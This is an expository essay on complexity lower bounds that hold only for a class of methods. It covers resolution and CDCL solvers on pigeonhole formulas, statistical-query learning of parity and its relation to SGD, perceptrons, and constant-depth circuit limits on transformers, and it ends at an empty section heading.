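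If a clause needs the pigeon clauses of s pigeons, each of those s pigeons can swap with each of the other k − s. Each of the s pigeons has a suitable starting arrangement, since otherwise the clause would follow without that pigeon's clause. Every swap yields a different variable, so the clause contains at least s(k − s) variables, which is at least 2k²/9 when s is between k/3 and 2k/3.

The original refutation therefore has at least (18/17)^(m/2) wide clauses, or about 1.029^m. This bound grows exponentially, but it is small at first. For 100 pigeons, the formula has 490,150 clauses, while the bound guarantees only about 17 wide clauses in a refutation. For 1,000 pigeons, it guarantees more than two trillion. Orshansky (2025), in *Resolution Lower Bounds Via The Pigeonhole Principle*, gives the slightly larger bound 2^(n/20), which is only 32 for 100 holes. Readers need the constants that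 Ω notation hides to know how a method behaves at a particular size.

The proof relies on every line of a refutation being a single clause. Making A1 true makes every clause containing A1 true, however long it is, so a limited number of settings can remove all the wide clauses. The same setting would only simplify an inequality such as "at most one of these hundred pigeons is in hole A". The argument therefore doesn't extend to proof systems whose lines can express counts.

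### How a solver's run becomes a resolution proof

Most leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. Beame, in *Proof Complexity and Its Applications*, sets out the algorithm, which repeats four operations:

1. Propagate: if all but one of a clause's literals are false, make the remaining one true, and repeat until nothing more follows.
2. Decide: if there is no conflict and some variables have no value, pick one and guess its value.
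3. Learn: if every literal in some clause is false, trace the conflict back to its causes and add a clause that rules out that combination.
4. Jump back: undo decisions until the new clause forces a value, then carry on.

Sometimes the solver restarts, undoing all its decisions but keeping the clauses it has learned. It reports that the formula is unsatisfiable if it reaches a conflict with no decisions left to undo.

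On the formula for four pigeons, a solver might start by guessing that A1 is true. Propagation makes A2, A3 and A4 false. The solver then guesses that B2 is true, which makes B3 and B4 false. Pigeon 3 now has only hole C, so C3 is true and C4 is false. Pigeon 4 has no hole left, so the clause A4 ∨ B4 ∨ C4 is false.

The solver starts its analysis from this false clause and resolves it, one after another, with the clauses that forced the recent values:

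| Resolve with | Result |
|---|---|
| ¬C3 ∨ ¬C4 | A4 ∨ B4 ∨ ¬C3 |
| A3 ∨ B3 ∨ C3 | A3 ∨ B3 ∨ A4 ∨ B4 |
| ¬B2 ∨ ¬B4 | A3 ∨ B3 ∨ A4 ∨ ¬B2 |
| ¬B2 ∨ ¬B3 | A3 ∨ A4 ∨ ¬B2 |

It stops there because only one literal in the result, ¬B2, involves a variable assigned since the second decision. The learned clause means that if pigeon 2 is in hole B, then pigeon 3 or 4 is in hole A. The solver undoes that decision. Since A3 and A4 are still false, the learned clause makes B2 false, so pigeon 2 has to go in hole C. Pigeons 3 and 4 then both need hole B, which is another conflict, and analysing it gives the clause ¬A1. The solver still has to go through similar reasoning for holes B and C, because resolution has no rule for repeating an argument with the names changed.

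Every step in the analysis of a conflict is a resolution step, so writing out the analyses of all the conflicts in order gives a resolution refutation. Each analysis resolves on a variable at most once, so with N variables it takes at most N steps. Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal, in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011), conclude that the refutation is at most N times as long as the sequence of decisions in the run. The pigeonhole formula has about n² variables, and Haken's exponential bound is still exponential after dividing by n², so the solver needs exponentially many decisions.

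The bound holds however the solver chooses its decisions, whichever clause it learns from a conflict, and however often it restarts. Better heuristics or faster code can't avoid it as long as the program's reasoning amounts to resolution on the original clauses. The bound doesn't apply to satisfiable formulas, since these have no refutation.

### Whether resolution is more powerful than the solvers

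A class can be much more powerful than a method it contains. If that were true of resolution and solvers, lower bounds for resolution would still apply to solvers, but a short resolution refutation would not mean that a solver could find a proof of similar length. By 2004, Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal had proved a partial converse: clause learning can reproduce any resolution refutation with at most N times as many steps, provided that it may restart at will and, unlike ordinary solvers, may make decisions about variables that already have values.

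In 2009, Atserias, Fichte and Thurley, and independently Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche, proved a converse for the standard algorithm. The proof still assumes an ideal decision strategy, as *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014) explains. *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (Vinyals, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche's analysis allows the run to be longer than the refutation by a factor of order N⁴, which later work reduced to N³. It also shows that some increase is unavoidable with standard learning schemes, because some formulas have resolution refutations of linear length but require CDCL proofs of quadratic length.

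Real solvers don't meet the conditions of these theorems. They have to make decisions without knowing the refutation, and finding a nearly shortest one is NP-hard (covered in Atserias, 2025, *Proof Complexity and Its Relations to SAT-Solving*). Vinyals and colleagues cite proofs that a solver can't match resolution if it decides on variables in a fixed order or by rules like VSIDS, a common heuristic that favours variables from recent conflicts. Nobody knows whether solvers need restarts to match resolution. *Towards a Complexity-theoretic Understanding of Restarts in SAT solvers* (2020) reports that a solver with ideal decisions and no restarts is strictly more powerful than regular resolution, in which no chain of steps may resolve on the same variable twice.

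A more realistic guarantee covers formulas with narrow refutations, in which every clause has at most some fixed number w of literals. According to *On CDCL-based proof systems with the ordered decision strategy* (2019), a solver with random decisions and suitable restarts can efficiently match any such refutation. There are only about N^w clauses of that width, so a narrow refutation never has to be very long. The guarantee doesn't cover pigeonhole formulas, because with n holes each pigeon clause has n literals, which is more than any fixed w once n is large enough.

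### Short pigeonhole proofs outside resolution

Extended resolution adds one operation, which introduces a new variable to name a compound statement. Stephen Cook showed that this is enough to prove the pigeonhole principle by removing one pigeon and one hole at a time. With four pigeons and holes A, B and C, the argument moves any of pigeons 1 to 3 that is in hole C to pigeon 4's hole, then removes pigeon 4 and hole C. The new variable A1′ means that pigeon 1 is in hole A after the move. It is true exactly when A1 is true or both C1 and A4 are true.

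If the original arrangement had no shared holes, the new one has three pigeons in holes A and B, again without sharing. A fixed pattern of resolution steps derives each clause of the smaller formula, and repeating the reduction leads to two pigeons in one hole. For n holes, the total proof length grows only like n⁴. The pigeonhole principle also has short proofs in Frege systems, which use the axioms and rules found in logic textbooks and allow any formula as a line. Pitassi, Beame and Impagliazzo (1993) credit Buss with polynomial-size Frege proofs in 1987. According to Beame's notes, extended resolution can match any Frege proof with at most a polynomial increase in length.

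Cutting planes, another proof system, can count. It treats true as 1 and false as 0 and turns each clause into an inequality. For example, ¬A1 ∨ ¬A2 becomes A1 + A2 ≤ 1. Bonet, Esteban and colleagues, in *On the Relative Complexity of Resolution Refinements and Cutting Planes Proof Systems*, describe its rules, which allow adding inequalities, multiplying them by positive integers, and dividing them with rounding. For hole A, adding the inequalities for pigeons 1, 2 and 3 gives

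2A1 + 2A2 + 2A3 ≤ 3.

Dividing by 2 gives a limit of 1.5 on A1 + A2 + A3, which rounds down to 1 because the sum is a whole number. Adding twice this result to the three inequalities that pair pigeon 4 with the others gives

3A1 + 3A2 + 3A3 + 3A4 ≤ 5,

and dividing by 3 and rounding down again gives A1 + A2 + A3 + A4 ≤ 1. The same steps for holes B and C show that the twelve variables add up to at most 3. But the four pigeon clauses require them to add up to at least 4, which is a contradiction. With n holes the number of steps grows like n³.

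Cutting planes can also reproduce any resolution refutation at similar length, so it is strictly more powerful than resolution. But some formulas are hard for cutting planes too. *Monotone Circuit Lower Bounds from Resolution* (Garg, Göös and colleagues, 2020) shows how to turn formulas that are hard for resolution into ones that are hard for cutting planes. The same method also yields monotone circuit lower bounds.

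Solvers can also use symmetry. The holes are interchangeable, so if the pigeons had a valid arrangement, renaming the holes would give one with pigeon 1 in hole A and pigeon 2 in hole B. A solver with symmetry breaking can therefore add the clauses A1 and B2 before it starts. Pigeons 3 and 4 then both need hole C, and propagation finds the conflict without any guesses. The rest of the program can be ordinary CDCL. Haken's bound doesn't apply because it concerns proofs from the original clauses, and the added clauses generally have no short resolution derivation from those.

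Some working solvers go beyond resolution in these ways. *A (Biased) Proof Complexity Survey* (Nordström, 2015) lists Gaussian elimination, counting constraints and extended resolution among the additions to the best CDCL solvers. Gaussian elimination helps with Tseitin formulas, which encode inconsistent equations modulo 2 and are also hard for resolution. Whether a lower bound covers a particular solver therefore depends on which of these features the solver has and whether it uses them on the formula in question. CDCL remains the core of the best solvers even though stronger proof systems exist. A system with shorter proofs is not always easier to search, and Beame remarks that people seem better able to use proofs in simpler systems.

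### Success on industrial formulas

Vinyals and colleagues report that CDCL solvers can handle real-world formulas with millions of variables and clauses. A pigeonhole formula with 1,000 pigeons has fewer than a million variables, yet by Haken's theorem no solver confined to resolution can be expected to refute it. This is possible because the theorem guarantees only one hard formula of each size, and formulas from software checking can have short refutations even when they are much larger.

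Beame and Pitassi also studied random formulas, whose clauses each contain three literals chosen at random. They proved that, for any fixed ε > 0, if a random formula has N variables and at most N^(6/5 − ε) clauses, then with probability approaching 1 any refutation of it has exponential size. Almost all formulas drawn this way are therefore hard for resolution once they have enough clauses to be unsatisfiable. But engineers don't draw formulas at random, so this result doesn't predict how a solver will perform on their formulas.

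Theorists still can't fully explain why solvers do so well on industrial formulas, and past success doesn't guarantee success in a new application. For example, a formula for scheduling 1,000 jobs into 999 slots, with at most one job per slot, contains the pigeonhole formula. Unless another constraint also makes the timetable impossible, a solver that uses only resolution faces the same exponential bound, even if it has solved many larger formulas.

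## Statistical queries: looking for a method outside the class

Extended resolution and cutting planes have short proofs of the pigeonhole principle, but a solver still has to search for them. Other lower bounds apply to classes that exclude some easy-to-run method. In learning theory, for example, most algorithms need only averages over the data. No such algorithm can learn parity functions efficiently, but Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving linear equations, learns them in well under a second.

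### Learning from averages

Suppose a learner has to identify an unknown function from labelled examples, each consisting of a random string of n bits and the function's value on that string. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) replaces the examples with an oracle. The learner chooses a tolerance τ and a function q that takes a single labelled example and returns a value between −1 and 1. The oracle returns a number within τ of the average of q over all possible examples. For instance, the learner can estimate how often the first bit equals the label, to within 0.001. A statistical-query algorithm learns only from such answers, and it is efficient if its running time, its number of queries and 1/τ are all polynomial in n.

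Anyone with real data can answer a query by averaging over roughly 1/τ² examples, which is a million when τ = 0.001. Kearns introduced the model to deal with wrong labels. If noise flips each label with probability η, every correlation between the label and a function of the input is multiplied by 1 − 2η. The learner can divide by that factor, so an algorithm that needs only averages still works on noisy data.

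The class is broad. Kearns found statistical-query versions of nearly every efficient learning algorithm then known, including methods for learning high-dimensional boxes and, on symmetric data, linear separators. The notable exception was the algorithm for learning parity functions. Ding and Hua (2023), in *SQ Lower Bounds for Random Sparse Planted Vector Problem*, still count most machine-learning algorithms as members of the class.

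### Why no such algorithm learns parity

In this problem the unknown function is the parity of the bits in a secret set of positions. With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible secrets. Any two different functions of this kind agree on exactly half of all inputs. For example, the parities of bits {1, 3} and bits {1, 2} agree exactly when bits 2 and 3 are equal, which is true for half of all inputs.

For the proof, we write labels as 1 and −1 and define the correlation of two functions as the average of their product. Any two different parity functions then have correlation 0. Let q(x, ℓ) be any query on an input x and its label ℓ.

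1. We can write q(x, ℓ) as a(x) + ℓ·b(x), where a(x) is the mean of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. The average of a(x) is the same whatever the secret, so the learner can gain information only from the correlation between b and the unknown parity function.
2. Since the parity functions are mutually uncorrelated, they act like perpendicular axes in a space of 2ⁿ dimensions, and the correlations of b with them are its coordinates. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of these coordinates add up to the average of b², which is at most 1. So b can have a correlation larger than τ, positive or negative, with at most 1/τ² parity functions.
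3. Let the oracle answer with the average of a(x). This is within τ of the true value for every other parity function, so the query rules out at most 1/τ² secrets.

The learner could have worked out these answers without any data. For n = 100 there are about 1.27 × 10³⁰ secrets, and with τ = 0.001 each query rules out at most a million. Narrowing them down to one therefore takes about 1.3 × 10²⁴ queries, or forty million years at a billion queries a second.

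The constant depends on the details of the model. Kearns allowed only queries with values 0 and 1. Each of these rules out a quarter as many secrets, so his version needs four times as many queries. *Characterizing Statistical Query Learning* (Szörényi, 2009) gives a short proof that also covers functions that are only nearly uncorrelated, but its lower bound on the number of queries is about half as large.

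Accepting a rough answer doesn't help much. A rule that predicts 51 per cent of labels correctly has correlation 0.02 with the target. By the same use of Pythagoras's theorem, a single rule can be this accurate for at most 2,500 of the parity functions.

This theorem needs no unproved assumption, unlike a conditional hardness result. It bounds the number of queries and holds however long the learner computes between them. It depends on the tolerance, because an exact average could encode the whole secret in its digits. The limit to one example per query matters less. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2003) proves that queries about groups of up to order log n examples do not enlarge the set of problems on which a learner can beat guessing. Queries about larger groups do enlarge that set.

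### Solving for the secret

A learner that sees noise-free examples can treat each one as an equation. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the secret set and 0 if it is not. The label, written as 0 or 1 again, is then the sum modulo 2 of the sᵢ for the positions where the input has a 1. With four bits, the data might be:

| Input | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
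| 1110 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 |
| 0101 | 0 | s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, the first gives s₁ = 1, and the last gives s₄ = 0, so the secret set is {1, 3}.

This is Gaussian elimination, which also helps SAT solvers with formulas that are hard for resolution. For 100 bits it needs 100 independent equations. Some random examples repeat information from earlier ones, but 110 examples are enough with probability above 99.9 per cent. The calculation takes about n³ steps for n bits, or a million steps here. Answering a single statistical query to within 0.001 also takes about a million examples.

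Elimination is outside the class because it uses every bit of every example exactly and adds dozens of examples together. This also makes it sensitive to wrong labels. If the third label in the table were wrong, the same steps would give the secret set {2, 4}, which is wrong in all four positions.

Kearns's theorem is therefore poor evidence about how hard noise-free parity is. A researcher who knew only the theorem and that nearly every learning algorithm fell within its scope might well have wrongly concluded that the problem was intractable.

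### Parity with wrong labels

Suppose that noise flips each label with probability η. Blum and his co-authors calculate that the sum of s labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s. With 100 bits, elimination typically obtains each sᵢ as a sum of about 50 labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the probability that such a sum is correct exceeds one half by less than one part in a thousand trillion. A learner could restart with fresh examples until 100 independent ones all had correct labels, but that would take about three trillion attempts.

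Blum and colleagues found a better method, which adds far fewer labels together. It collects many more examples than elimination needs and looks for small groups whose inputs nearly cancel. For 100 bits, we can divide each input into four blocks of 25 and start with about 134 million examples.

1. Sort the examples into groups that have the same last block. In each group, pick one example, add it modulo 2 to each of the others, and discard it. The last block of every remaining input is now zero.
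2. Do the same for the third block and then the second. At least 34 million inputs remain. They are zero outside the first block, and each is a sum of eight original examples.
3. Look for the input 1000…0, which is among them with probability about 63 per cent. The sum of its eight labels is an estimate of s₁.

When a quarter of the labels are wrong, this estimate is correct about 50.2 per cent of the time. Repeating it around two million times with fresh examples and taking a majority vote makes the answer reliable. Shifting the positions round gives the other bits of the secret. In total, this takes a few hundred trillion examples, far more than the 110 that are enough without noise but far below 10²⁴.

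With the best choice of block size, the method needs time and examples of order 2^(O(n/log n)), which is modestly better than the statistical-query bound of close to 2ⁿ. This gain is enough for the method to run in polynomial time when the learner knows that the secret lies within the first log n · log log n positions (up to a constant factor). No efficient statistical-query algorithm can learn this smaller class, because it still contains more than polynomially many parity functions, all mutually uncorrelated. Blum and colleagues present it as the first known class that is learnable with noise but not from statistical queries.

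Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for secrets that can lie anywhere. The problem is closely related to decoding random linear codes, which coding theorists have long found hard. Cryptographers have designed encryption and identification schemes that are secure only if parity with noise is hard.

The same theorem is misleading for parity without noise but roughly agrees with expert belief for parity with noise. This is probably because noise destroys the exact relations between labels that elimination needs but leaves averages usable. Lattice algorithms, which beat a statistical-query bound on a different problem, also seem to need nearly noiseless data, according to Ding and Hua. Anyone applying a statistical-query bound should therefore check how noisy the real data is.

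### Whether gradient descent belongs to the class

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A loss measures the network's error on an example, and the gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Each training step averages the gradient over a batch of examples and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch at each step.

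Each entry of the averaged gradient is an average of a function of one example, which is the kind of quantity a statistical query returns. Still, whether gradient descent can learn parity depends on the batch size, as Abbe and Sandon (2020) showed in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. With one example per step and specially chosen starting weights, SGD can learn anything that some polynomial-time algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. With very large batches and a modest amount of noise in the gradient, no network of polynomial size can learn parity in polynomially many steps, whatever its starting weights.

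Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out where the change happens. They limit gradient entries to the range from −1 to 1 and let the computer round each one to a multiple of ρ. For a batch of b examples, they prove three results:

- If bρ is less than 1/8, SGD on a suitable network can simulate any learner that uses examples.
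- If bρ² is greater than a logarithmic factor, SGD can do no more than a statistical-query algorithm.
- Whatever b is, SGD with fine enough rounding can do at least as much as a statistical-query algorithm.

The range between the first two conditions is open, and it is wide:

| Rounding unit ρ | SGD can simulate any learner if the batch is smaller than | SGD is no stronger than statistical queries if the batch exceeds this number times a logarithmic factor |
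|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁷ | 16 | 16,384 |
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 128 | about 1 million |
| 2⁻²⁴ | about 2 million | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Precision matters because a precise average reveals individual examples. In a batch of four examples, the share whose first bit is 1 must be a multiple of 0.25, so a reported value of 0.27 with an error below 0.125 means that exactly one example starts with 1. The learner can ask at the same time for the share that starts with 1 and also has a 1 in the second position, the third position, and so on. Because only one example starts with 1, these answers give the rest of its bits.

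When several examples match the chosen opening bits, the learner extends the opening by one bit and tries again on a new batch. On average, it needs a number of batches proportional to n to recover a complete example. It can then run Gaussian elimination, or any other program, on the recovered examples. With coarser rounding, the learner can't tell one matching example from none, so this method no longer works.

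The lower bound also applies to gradient descent with large batches. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that the number of statistical queries equals the number of training steps times the number of weights, so a million steps on a network with a million weights correspond to 10¹² queries. With ρ = 2⁻⁷, the matching tolerance is ρ/8, or about 0.001. Learning a parity of 100 bits at that tolerance takes about 10²⁴ queries, so this training run will fail for almost every secret, whatever the design of the network.

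### Ordinary networks

The universal network in these proofs is in effect a computer built from weights that receives its input through gradients. Abbe and Sandon concede that there may be no practical reason to train such a network. They designed it to show that nobody can prove a general negative result about SGD without some further restriction, such as large batches, coarse rounding or an ordinary starting point.

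Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the network "highly synthetic" and cite several experiments in which standard networks trained by SGD struggled to learn parity. So although small-batch SGD is formally outside the class, ordinary networks perform on parity much as if they were limited to statistical queries.

Even so, the bound isn't a safe guide to other problems. Barzilai and Shamir call the formal link between statistical queries and SGD "tenuous". A statistical-query bound assumes the worst answers the tolerance allows, like the uninformative ones in the parity proof. In real SGD, the error in a gradient comes from the random choice of examples and isn't chosen to mislead. For some tasks, including estimating the mean of random matrices, the statistical-query model predicts worse performance than SGD achieves.

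They therefore prove limits on plain SGD directly. Suppose the label depends on only one direction in a space of d dimensions, and the network has a single unit in its first layer. Each step changes that unit's weights by a multiple of the current example. If the gradient carries almost no information about the target, the weights move much like a random walk, and their alignment with the right direction stays around 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. The full theorem covers wider and deeper networks, as long as rare, very large gradients don't dominate training. It implies that two-layer networks can't learn certain periodic functions, which are continuous relatives of parity, from polynomially many examples. This bound is still class-relative, but the class includes a procedure much closer to what engineers run.

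### Using the same examples twice

Barzilai and Shamir assume a new example at every step, but real training often goes through the same data many times. Recent work shows that repeating the data even once can matter. This work compares SGD with a narrower class, correlational statistical query methods, which use only averages of the label times some function of the input. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) describes this class as a common source of lower bounds for methods like SGD.

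For example, let z be the component of a normally distributed input along an unknown direction, and let the label be z³ − 3z. This label has no correlation with any linear or quadratic function of the input, so ordinary SGD is slow to find the direction, needing about d² examples. The square of the label does correlate with z². A correlational query can't use the square, but two consecutive gradient steps on the same batch can, because the second gradient depends on weights that were already updated using the label.

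*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) confirms that with this kind of reuse, the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to d whenever the label is a polynomial in z, but notes that reuse may not be optimal for some harder targets. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) finds that with a small enough learning rate, SGD needs as many examples with reuse as without it.

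None of this helps with parity. When labels are only 1 or −1, their squares are always 1, and step 1 of the parity proof turns every statistical query into a correlational one. In the simplest case, the two SGD steps together still compute a function of one example at a time, so SGD with reuse is outside the correlational class but still within Kearns's broader statistical query class.

Two papers from 2025 show that the results on parity depend on fresh data. When the secret contains only k of the d positions, with k fixed, there are about d^k possible secrets, and a statistical-query learner can test them all. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* reports that this many queries corresponds to about d^(k−1) examples. A variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient entry comes close to that number, but the paper calls the question "more subtle" when training can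 reuse examples. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* proves a lower bound for low-precision SGD on the same problem, which also applies only to training on fresh examples.

Abbe and colleagues cover the extreme case, in which every step uses the same m examples. If ρ is less than 1/(8m), gradient descent on a suitable network can simulate any learner that works from m examples. If the rounding is coarse relative to m, gradient descent can do no more than statistical queries can. The simulation result again relies on a specially built network, so it leaves open how much an ordinary network gains on parity from repeated passes over its data.

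## Bounded-depth networks: finding the resource that was held fixed

Computing a known parity function is a different problem from learning an unknown one from examples. Some networks are too simple in structure to compute the parity of their input bits, whatever their weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved this for one kind of network in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, and many people took the result to apply to neural networks in general.

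### Perceptrons

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised the perceptron in 1957. In the version that Minsky and Papert studied, each unit in a first layer reads some of the input bits and outputs 0 or 1. A final unit computes a weighted sum of these values and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of input bits that any first-layer unit reads. Minsky and Papert thought the design was attractive only if the order stayed small, because then many simple local units could work in parallel.

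Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron that computes the parity of n bits must have order n, so at least one of its units has to read every bit.

1. Suppose a perceptron of order k computes parity. Rearranging the input bits doesn't change their parity, so we can average the perceptron's total over all rearrangements and it will still fall on the correct side of the threshold.
2. We can rewrite each first-layer unit as a weighted sum of tests for whether all the bits in some group of at most k are 1. An input with t ones contains t(t − 1)/2 pairs of ones, t(t − 1)(t − 2)/6 triples, and so on. The averaged total is therefore a polynomial in t of degree at most k.
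3. This polynomial must be above the threshold when t is odd and not above it when t is even. It crosses the threshold n times as t goes from 0 to n, and a polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times. So k is at least n.

They also showed that the order needed to decide whether a figure in an image is connected grows with the size of the image.

The parity proof depends on the limit on how many bits a unit reads. Without that limit, n first-layer units are enough to compute the parity of n bits. Unit j tests whether at least j of the bits are 1, and the units have weights of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. If three bits are 1, the first three units output 1 and the total is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If four are 1, the total is 0. Rosenblatt had already proved that perceptrons with enough unrestricted units can solve any classification problem.

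Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem for deeper networks. In their book, they judged that extending perceptrons to more layers would be "sterile". In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about machines whose first-layer units are themselves perceptrons, but that they believed such machines could do little more than a low-order perceptron. The machine just described is a counterexample, since each test for "at least j ones" is a perceptron of order 1. In the 1988 edition, they still predicted that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up.

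H. D. Block objected in an early review that the book dealt with a severely limited class of machines. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) examines how the field nevertheless came to believe that it had to abandon neural networks. Olazaran attributes this "official interpretation" to the rise of symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit rules and symbols, and to its search for legitimacy. Specialists could interpret the debate in several ways, and they rewrote its official history when neural networks revived in the late 1980s. Minsky and Papert denied that their book had caused the decline of the 1970s and blamed the lack of any learning rule better than Rosenblatt's. Papert (1988) remarked that the standard history gave him a role in a "romantic story".

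### Parity with a fixed number of layers

Parity is one of the problems with an exponential lower bound for constant-depth circuits. These circuits have a constant number d of layers of AND and OR gates, and they may negate input bits. Unlike Minsky and Papert's theorem, the parity bound puts no limit on how many bits a gate reads. AC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits solve with polynomially many gates.

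Two-layer circuits are easy to analyse. Suppose a circuit meant to compute parity is an OR of ANDs, and one AND gate ignores some bit. If that gate outputs 1, flipping the bit leaves the circuit's answer at 1 but changes the parity. Every AND gate that can output 1 must therefore read all n bits, and therefore outputs 1 on only one input. Half of the 2ⁿ inputs have odd parity, so the circuit needs 2^(n−1) AND gates, or about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ for 64 bits.

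With three layers, 2,177 gates are enough. We split the 64 bits into eight blocks of eight, compute each block's parity, and then compute the parity of the eight results. We can write an eight-bit parity either as an OR of 128 ANDs or as an AND of 128 ORs. If the blocks use ANDs of ORs and the last step uses an OR of ANDs, the two layers of AND gates are adjacent and merge into one.

In general, d layers allow d − 1 rounds of small parities, each on n^(1/(d−1)) bits. For 2²⁰ bits, or about a million, this construction gives the following sizes:

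| Layers | Bits in each small parity | Gates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,024 | about 2 × 10³¹¹ |
| 5 | 32 | about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 6 | 16 | about 4.6 billion |
| 11 | 4 | about 5.6 million |
| 21 | 2 | about 4.2 million |

Johan Håstad proved that no circuit of fixed depth does much better. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of his bound that also covers circuits that are right on only some inputs. A circuit with d layers and s gates gives the correct parity on at most a fraction ½ + 2^(−κn/(log s)^(d−1)) of inputs, for some constant κ > 0. If the circuit is always right, this bound must be at least 1, so κn/(log s)^(d−1) is at most 1 and the circuit needs at least 2^((κn)^(1/(d−1))) gates.

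The proof sets most of the input bits at random and leaves the rest free. As in gate elimination, this leaves parity or its negation on the free bits, which is just as sensitive to each free bit as before. But AND and OR gates become much simpler, because a single 0 makes an AND output 0 and a single 1 makes an OR output 1. Håstad's switching lemma makes this precise for an OR of ANDs that each read at most w bits. If each bit stays free with probability p, then with probability at least 1 − (5pw)^t we can rewrite the result as an AND of ORs that each read fewer than t bits.

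1. A first round of random settings leaves a constant share of the bits free, and no gate in the bottom layer then reads more than about log s bits.
2. We apply the lemma with w and t both about log s and p = 1/(10w). Each rewrite fails with probability at most 2^(−t), which is small enough for all of them to succeed at once. The rewritten gates merge with the layer above, so the circuit loses a layer while the number of free bits falls by a factor of about log s.
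3. After d − 2 repetitions, two layers remain, and their bottom gates read about log s bits each. A two-layer circuit for parity needs gates that read every free bit, so n/(log s)^(d−2) is at most about log s, up to constants. Rearranging gives Håstad's bound.

Arora and Barak describe such proofs as showing that small circuits can't make enough progress towards the output. Here each layer contributes a limited amount, and the number of layers is fixed. If the depth can grow like log n, a tree of two-bit parities needs only about 4n gates (last row of the table).

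The bound also doesn't apply to circuits with majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Fixing a few inputs generally doesn't determine such a gate's output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve when they may use majority gates. It contains parity, multiplication, division and sorting. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that nobody has even proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P.

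### Transformers as shallow circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small network then transforms each position separately. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one output token. The number of layers doesn't change with the length of the text, and each layer can process all positions at once, so a forward pass resembles a circuit of fixed depth.

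*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves, without unproven assumptions, that a transformer whose numbers have on the order of log n bits for an input of n tokens can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single pass. A circuit simulating the pass needs majority gates to average over n positions. If the numbers have a constant number of bits, AND and OR gates are enough, and the pass lies in AC⁰. Håstad's bound then applies, so on long random inputs the transformer can compute parity in one pass with accuracy barely above chance, however it is trained.

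At logarithmic precision, the theorem shows only that transformers belong to TC⁰. To conclude that they can't solve a particular problem, we also need to know that the problem is outside TC⁰, and no one has proved this for most problems of interest. Researchers commonly assume that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, the class of problems that can be solved by polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates with depth about log n.

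| Problem | Precision | What the claim "one pass can't solve it" requires |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Constant | Nothing further |
| Simulating every finite-state machine | Logarithmic | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Solving systems of linear equations | Logarithmic | TC⁰ ≠ P |
| Satisfiability of logical formulas | Logarithmic | TC⁰ ≠ NP |

*Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that proving some problem lies outside uniform TC⁰, where one simple program generates the circuits for all input lengths, would immediately give a limit on log-precision transformers. All such limits concern exact solutions on long enough inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a real transformer might easily solve the same problems on short ones.

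He and colleagues study a problem for which the assumption has much stronger consequences. There are 60 ways to rearrange five objects using an even number of swaps. The task is to find the combined effect of a list of n such rearrangements, g₁ to gₙ. A tree of depth log n can do this by combining neighbours in pairs. The problem lies outside TC⁰ if and only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

He and colleagues assume a slightly stronger version, in which every constant-depth circuit family of polynomial size fails on some input of every sufficiently large length. Under that assumption, any constant number of passes has accuracy at most 1/60 + n^(−k) on random lists, for any fixed k and large enough n, so the bound covers typical inputs as well as rare ones. Their proof scrambles the list by picking random rearrangements h₀ to hₙ and replacing each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. In the product, each h between the ends cancels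 with its inverse, and undoing h₀ and hₙ recovers the original answer. The scrambled list is completely random, so a circuit with a small advantage on random lists would also have an advantage on scrambled copies of the hardest list. Combining its answers to many copies would solve the problem on every list, which contradicts the assumption.

In their experiments, small transformers trained to answer without intermediate steps could follow about the first 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. They failed on longer lists even when they were trained with the correct running result at every position. This agrees with the theorem, but some of the other failures in the paper must have different causes. The much larger Qwen3 models scored at most 3 per cent without reasoning steps on lists of 4 to 16 rearrangements, and they did just as badly on addition modulo 60,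 which is in TC⁰.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

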